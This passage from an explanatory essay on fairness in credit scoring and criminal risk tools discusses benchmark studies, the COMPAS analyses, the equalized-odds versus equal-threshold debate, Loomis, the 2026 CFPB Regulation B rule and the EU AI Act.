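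The audit tests prices, so it cannot detect every form of discrimination in approvals. A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and still pass.

### Benchmarks of fairness methods

Benchmark studies compare many methods, but their data are often a poor guide to modern lending. Giang, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, tested four standard classifiers and six fairness methods on five public datasets, with groups defined by sex. They conclude that the fairness methods balance accuracy and fairness better than the standard classifiers.

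Some of the best fairness scores came from classifiers that were no better than chance. On German Credit, one combination of methods gave everyone the same prediction, so it had no gap in approval rates or error rates, and its balanced accuracy was 50%. On the largest dataset, AdaFair had the best result on six of nine measures, also with a balanced accuracy of 50%. AdaFair did better on the Taiwanese card data, where its balanced accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 61.3% for the best standard classifier. The combined gap in true and false positive rates also fell, from 6.6 points to 3.9.

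The datasets have other limits. German Credit dates from 1994 or earlier, and the 300 cases that Giang and colleagues used for testing would include only about 33 women with bad credit, too few for a reliable error rate. In another dataset, the outcome is whether the bank approved the application, so a model that predicts it well reproduces the bank's decisions, including its mistakes. In a third, a standard neural network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which suggests that the features nearly determine the outcome. The positive class is good credit in some datasets and bad credit in others, so the same fairness measure may compare people who repay or people who default, depending on the dataset.

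Some newer datasets also lack repayment outcomes. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses bank account ownership as its outcome, a stand-in for whether a digital lender in Africa should consider someone at all.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom became seriously delinquent within two years. A standard support vector machine missed all of them. A version that weighted missed defaulters four times as heavily as false alarms still missed 64%, and the share it caught was 12.7 percentage points lower among borrowers under 25 than among older ones. Adding a penalty for this gap during training cut it to 0.15 points without increasing the weighted error.

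Only about 217 of the defaulters were under 25, so chance alone could move the measured gap by about 6 points in either direction. Song and colleagues equalised the share of defaulters caught in each age group, which protects the lender more than the applicant. Their penalty works by raising young people's risk scores, so it would tend to deny loans to more young people who would have repaid.

### When the economy changes before the labels do

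If a model predicts default over two years, the newest loans with complete outcomes are two years old. A recession or recovery in the meantime can change the risk of default without changing applicants' recorded features.

The opening example shows how this affects errors. Suppose the lender keeps denying the same 150 people in A and 200 in B while everyone's risk rises by half in a recession or falls by half in a recovery.

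| | Before | Recession | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers who default, A | 4.7% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Approved borrowers who default, B | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| People who would repay but are denied, A | 10% | 7.1% | 12.6% |
| People who would repay but are denied, B | 10% | 2.9% | 15.6% |

The false positive rates, which were equal before, diverge in both the recession and the recovery, and group B does worse in the recovery. The lender is also more likely to notice its mistakes in a recession, because losses on approved loans rise and force it to react. In a recovery, its loans perform well, and the extra wrongful denials do not appear in its accounts.

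No method that uses only features can detect such a change. Early missed payments on recent loans can give some warning, but only about the people the lender approved.

### What outsiders can measure

An outsider who has only applications and decisions can compare denial rates across groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity needs no repayment data, unlike criteria based on error rates. But a difference in denial rates may reflect a difference in risk.

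Auditors can use repayment records for approved loans to compare default rates among people who paid the same interest rate. Coots and colleagues recommend this test to regulators because the records are usually easy to obtain and the test doesn't require access to the lender's model. US lenders are generally barred from recording race or sex for loans other than mortgages, so auditors have to infer them from names and addresses, which can make racial gaps look smaller than they are.

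The false positive rate is the hardest to measure, because it requires outcomes for people who never got a loan. An outsider needs random approvals, a natural experiment such as the bank exams, or a substitute such as repayment of other debts.

Even complete repayment data would not show why a score treats groups differently. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the score combines people's financial records with a feature that only reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the score measures wealth, which directly determines who repays and happens to differ between groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both. An auditor could not tell the cases apart from those three variables, and adding the features would not help without knowing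 why each one predicts repayment.

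## Legal and ethical arguments over unequal errors

People who agree on every error rate in an audit can still disagree about whether the rates reveal an injustice, often because they disagree about whom a court or lender should treat alike. One side compares people who had the same outcome, and another compares people who looked equally risky when the decision was made. Other critics object that unfair decisions shaped the arrest and loan records, so both comparisons rely on distorted data.

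### The same outcome, the same chance of a mistake

ProPublica objected that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. On this view, if courts must make some mistakes to protect the public, people who will not reoffend should face the same risk of a mistake whatever their race. Hardt, Price and Srebro make a similar argument about lending.

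The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that error rates come closer to measuring fairness than predictive value does, because fairness is mostly about what the state does to people. Predictive value helps a judge decide what to believe about a flagged person.

The usual reply is that nobody knows the outcome at the time of the decision. In the earlier example with two scores, equalized odds meant flagging a random 7% of group B's low scorers, who had a 20% risk, but nobody in group A with the same risk. A court could give the people it flagged no reason except that flagging them makes the two groups' error rates match. Defenders of equal error rates can answer that a court should collect better information about the group with more wrongful flags. That would avoid the random flags, but it takes time and may not close the gap.

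### The same risk, the same threshold

Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors argue that the threshold, the level of risk that justifies detaining someone, should be the same for every defendant. If a court detained some defendants at a 30% risk but required 40% for another group, it would accept more danger to the public from that group. On this view, unequal error rates are weak evidence of discrimination, because they also depend on people far from the threshold. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, quote the warning by Corbett-Davies and his co-authors that "threshold-based decisions will typically yield error metrics that also differ by group".

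Menghani and colleagues accept the warning but think it excuses too much. Suppose everyone in group A has a 51% risk of reoffending and everyone in group B has a 49% risk. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rate is 100% in A and zero in B. A 2-point difference in risk seems a poor justification for that gap. If the risks were 99% and 1%, the same gap would be much easier to defend.

They propose a position between the two. Among people who turn out negative, a group with a higher average risk may have a higher false positive rate, as long as

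gap in false positive rates ≤ λ × gap in average risk.

Here λ is the cost of a false negative plus the cost of a false positive, divided by the cost assigned to the gap itself. When λ is zero, the false positive rates must be equal. When λ is very large, almost any gap that accompanies a difference in risk is allowed. If all three costs are equal, λ is 2, and the justified gap is 4 points in the first example and the full 100 in the second. If a false negative instead costs eight times as much as a false positive, and the other two costs stay equal, λ rises to 9 and the justified gap in the first example rises to 18 points.

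The formula makes the disagreement explicit but cannot settle it, since someone still has to decide how bad a gap is. A defender of equal thresholds could also reply that the 51% example shows a problem with sharp cut-offs, because two people in the same group with risks of 51% and 49% would be treated just as differently. The remedy might be a milder or more gradual response to risk.

A lender that applies the same threshold to everyone also accepts the scores as they are, so it can reject every creditworthy member of a group whose records are uninformative. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the lender could have learned more about those applicants.

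### When the recorded outcome is biased

Both positions treat the recorded outcome as the truth. But if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, two people with the same risk of arrest can have different risks of offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that accuracy at predicting arrests is then the wrong baseline. They cite figures that put Black people at about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. A fairness adjustment that makes a model worse at predicting such arrests might make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime.

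This is a serious objection to any claim that fairness reduces public safety when the only evidence is arrest records. It does not establish that a particular adjustment is correct, because the adjustment has to match the size of the bias, which nobody can measure from the arrest records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that it could correct too much or too little. The bias also probably varies by offence. Police find most drug possession through their own searches, whereas victims report many violent crimes, so drug figures are a poor guide to the bias in arrests for violence.

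Developers could instead predict something closer to what courts care about, such as violent offences, but class imbalance makes the moral problem harder. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that violent rearrests are rare, so a developer must choose between predicting a more meaningful outcome and having plenty of data.

### Does race cause higher COMPAS scores?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also offer two kinds of evidence from COMPAS. The first concerns the scores in ProPublica's data. They treated race like the treatment in a medical trial and asked how much scores differed between Black defendants and others who were otherwise similar. They used three methods:

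- *Weighting* gives some people more influence on the average, so that the two groups have similar ages and other characteristics.
- *Matching* compares each Black defendant with similar people from other groups and drops people who have no good match.
- A *causal forest* uses many decision trees to sort people into similar sets, then compares scores within each set.

The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret them to mean that risk scores were 12% to 19% higher because of race, with criminal history and other characteristics held equal.

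Their list of variables does not support that description. It includes age, sex, marital status, custody status and legal status, but no measure of criminal history, which is central to recidivism scores. The estimates may therefore reflect differences in prior arrests. Unequal policing could have caused those differences, but that would not show that COMPAS treats people with the same record differently. The list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which depends on the risk scores, so adjusting for it would hide part of any real difference. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the results do not state a unit. If the outcome was the ten-point score, as the description of the data suggests, the difference is less than a fifth of a point.

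Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next trained a logistic regression on the same file and found that it amplified the racial disparity. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the file, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They call the file COMPAS's training data, but the outcome in it is the COMPAS score. The experiment therefore shows that a model imitating COMPAS exaggerates the racial difference in COMPAS's scores, but it cannot show what COMPAS added to the bias in arrests.

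Such exaggeration can arise without any racial bias in the algorithm. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, base rates of 20% and 5% differ by a factor of four, but the rules that maximise accuracy at those base rates flag 12.4% and 0.9% of people, a factor of about 14. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions at a 50% threshold tends to magnify differences in base rates. The harm to the people flagged is the same whatever the cause, but a lower threshold might reduce the exaggeration without any fairness constraint.

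### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The second kind of evidence comes from adding fairness constraints. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained models to predict the high-risk label, with and without a constraint, and checked the predictions against later arrests. Their confusion matrices treat low risk as the positive class, so their false positives are false negatives below, and vice versa. Each row covers 621 Black defendants and 623 others.

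| Model | Wrongly flagged, Black | Wrongly flagged, others | Rearrested but missed, Black | Rearrested but missed, others | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, first test | 17.5% | 6.1% | 41% | 69% | 74.2% |
| Demographic parity | 0.6% | 0.2% | 95% | 96% | 65.9% |
| No constraint, second test | 26.7% | 10.1% | 24% | 50% | 76.5% |
| Equalized odds | 7.5% | 2.7% | 51% | 72% | 75.9% |

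The demographic parity model flags similar shares of both groups because it rates 98% of people low risk. Its accuracy is only 1.4 percentage points higher than that of a rule that flags no one.

Biased arrests cannot account for all the misses. The model failed to flag 250 Black defendants and 171 people from other groups who were rearrested. Even if unequal policing explained half of the misses among Black defendants, 125 would remain. It would not explain the 171 misses in other groups, because correcting for the over-policing of Black people gives no reason to stop flagging everyone else.

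The equalized odds result is better evidence. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, while the gap in wrongful flags shrank from 17 points to 5. Someone who considers both errors equally bad could reasonably conclude that little accuracy was lost for this improvement. But the model flagged half as many people, and it missed 261 of the 441 people who were rearrested, up from 151. If a false negative is eight times as bad as a false positive, the weighted total of errors rises by 58%. A higher threshold for everyone might have produced a similar result, but the article does not test one. The gap in missed rearrests remained above 20 points, probably because the constraint applied to the COMPAS label and not to rearrest.

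Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's stronger argument rests on *model multiplicity*, computer scientists' term for the fact that many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. Some of these models have smaller gaps between groups than others, so a developer who has tried only one cannot know that narrowing its gap would reduce accuracy. Base rates still limit how far the gap can be narrowed, but a developer's current model may be far from that limit.

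### The mortgage results

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report similar results from an earlier study of US mortgage applications made in 2019. A standard model trained to predict approvals amplified the racial disparity in those approvals by over 13%. A fairness constraint then cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for other applicants.

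Under the constraint, overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, and accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15. Accuracy here means agreement with the lenders' original decisions, so the drop is a real loss if many of the newly approved applicants would have defaulted, but not if the original decisions were discriminatory. The data contain no repayment records, so they show that the constraint changes many decisions but not whether the new decisions are better.

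### When people respond to the consequences

All these arguments assume that people's behaviour is fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) let behaviour respond to the classifier, as in their earlier work on feedback. They now also let the institution choose the *stakes*, meaning how much better off a person is with a favourable classification than with an unfavourable one.

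In their model, everyone decides whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting income honestly, and complying has a private cost. A person complies if

cost ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR).

The term in brackets is how much following the rule lowers a person's chance of being flagged.

The impossibility proofs apply only when base rates differ, so an institution can avoid the conflict by making base rates equal. It first equalizes the error rates, making some decisions at random if necessary. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. With equal error rates and equal base rates, the predictive values are also equal.

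Suppose the costs of compliance are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. The classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If the stakes are 1.67 for everyone, 84% of X and 50% of Y comply. To bring Y up to 84%, the institution has to double the stakes for Y to 3.33, so the same classification has different consequences depending on a person's group.

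Penn and Patty prove that this inequality is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. It may be avoidable in other cases. If costs in X have the same mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 2, stakes of 3.33 for everyone lead 84% of each group to comply. Error rates, predictive values and consequences are then equal across the groups. But sometimes the only common stakes that achieve this equality are negative, so the institution would have to punish compliance. In one of their examples, this leaves only 16% of each group complying.

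Where unequal stakes are necessary, the group that finds compliance harder needs the larger incentive. A tax agency might offer that group a bigger reward. A court would more likely impose a longer sentence, which would punish people more severely because they face greater obstacles. Penn and Patty recommend neither, and present the result as a way to see the trade-off.

The model also fits some decisions better than others. In the model, people act first, knowing how the institution will classify them. Penn and Patty say that this suits tax compliance and benefit eligibility but not fixed facts such as past criminal history. Bail and lending fit only loosely, since the reoffending or default happens after the decision. The model better fits someone who pays bills on time to protect a credit score.

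### Changing the decision

The harm from unequal errors also depends on the consequences of a flag, which most fairness methods leave unchanged. In the earlier sentencing example, the groups' average penalties differed by 3.4 months among people who would not reoffend. If the maximum and minimum penalties were six months apart instead of two years, the averages would differ by less than one month. This would not require changing the classifier or telling the court anyone's race.

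A court could respond to a high risk of a missed hearing with reminders or transport, and a lender could offer a smaller loan instead of refusing, so wrongly flagged people would lose less. But in Penn and Patty's model, lower stakes weaken deterrence. Halving the common stakes from 1.67 would lower compliance from 84% to 69% in X and from 50% to 31% in Y. The effect in practice depends on how strongly people respond to the classifier, which Penn and Patty assume rather than measure.

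Equal risk scores do not guarantee equal consequences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of Virginia courts by Stevenson and Doleac, in which judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The judges also gave defendants younger than 23 sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score. Equalizing every error rate in the tool could leave both differences in place.

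### *Loomis* and the Constitution

In the best-known American ruling on a recidivism score, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said little about error rates. Eric Loomis was driving a car that had been used in a shooting, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing a COMPAS report that rated him high risk. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the report violated his right to due process. The court framed the question as whether the tool's secrecy or its use of gender made it unlawful at sentencing.

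The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) summarises two of its reasons. Loomis could see and challenge his risk scores, even though he could not examine how COMPAS calculated them. And taking gender into account makes a tool more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the court also found that the judge had relied on other, independent factors.

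The ruling bars judges from using the score to decide how long or severe a sentence should be, and requires that they receive written warnings with it. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* lists warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as higher risk. The court also called for continued monitoring as populations change, which can shift base rates.

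The court required a warning to judges that a disparity may exist, but set no limit on its size. It also did not decide whether using gender violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

An equal protection claim based on error rates alone would probably fail. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral government policy with racially unequal effects violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. But courts apply their strictest test when a government explicitly uses race, even to help a disadvantaged group.

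### US fair-lending law in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, bar lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, sex, age and several other traits. For decades, regulators recognised two kinds of violation. *Disparate treatment* means treating applicants differently because of a trait. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a group, without a sufficient business reason or when a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose.

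Disparate-impact analysis usually starts with selection rates, which can hide large differences in error rates. Suppose 10% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B would default. A lender denies 60% of the applicants who would default in each group, along with 10% of creditworthy applicants in A and 20% in B. It then approves 85% of A and 72% of B. B's approval rate is about 85% of A's, which passes the "four-fifths" guideline from employment law that many computer scientists use, although creditworthy applicants in B are twice as likely to be denied.

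The federal government has now abandoned disparate-impact liability under the Act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed changes to Regulation B that November and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removes the "effects test" and the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. KPMG (2026) explains that, in the CFPB's view, "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects.

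According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator has taken that position. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

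The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders could offer credit on easier terms to disadvantaged groups. These programmes were the clearest legal way to apply a different lending standard to a group. Lenders can no longer define eligibility by race, colour, national origin or sex. The new restrictions apply to programmes involving for-profit creditors (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

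The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn all three parts of the rule, including its narrower ban on discouraging applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360 (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

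Mortgage lenders are also still subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015. States can enforce their own laws too. But in other kinds of lending, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's proposal to require fairness constraints through disparate-impact law now has much weaker federal support.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates how developers build and test these systems more than it regulates their results. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act classifies other tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as "high-risk", which means they are legal but subject to extra duties.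 It also classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must use sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Their technical documentation must report accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used. These rules come closer to regulating error rates than anything in US lending law, but the Act sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify a fairness criterion, such as equalized odds or predictive parity. A provider could document a large difference in false positive rates and still argue that it had met its duties.

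Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so lenders and authorities should check the consolidated text for the date that applies.

### Are separate thresholds legal?

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires a decision-maker to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, and most of these laws make that difficult.

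| Law | What it mainly regulates | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| US equal protection | Government use of a trait, and discriminatory purpose | By race, almost never; by sex, only with a very strong justification |
| *Loomis* | How judges use a score | Not decided; accepted gender as an input under due process |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the CFPB reads it | Use of a trait | Not by race or sex; some use of age |
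| Fair Housing Act | Use of a trait, and selection rates | Not by race or sex |
| EU AI Act | Data, testing and documentation, including accuracy by group | Gives no permission |
| EU equality directives | Use of a trait, and unjustified effects on a group | Generally not by race or sex, with room for positive action |

Age is the main exception in US lending. A lender may include age in a statistically sound scoring system if age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, and the official commentary on Regulation B allows separate scorecards for some age groups. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums because of statistical risk. The same reasoning would make separate credit thresholds for men and women hard to defend.

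The law is less settled when a developer uses race or sex in training but not in the final decision, as some of the reweighting and resampling methods do. Hellman argues that US law probably allows developers to use race to decide which other features a model should include, because everyone then faces the same model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and argue that correcting bias added by an algorithm is not affirmative action. Their argument depends on showing that the algorithm added the bias, which their COMPAS experiment does not establish. Hellman's argument does not require showing this, but a court could still object that the developer chose the model because of its effect on a racial group.

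The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it requires safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. US lenders outside the mortgage market generally cannot process such data for this purpose.
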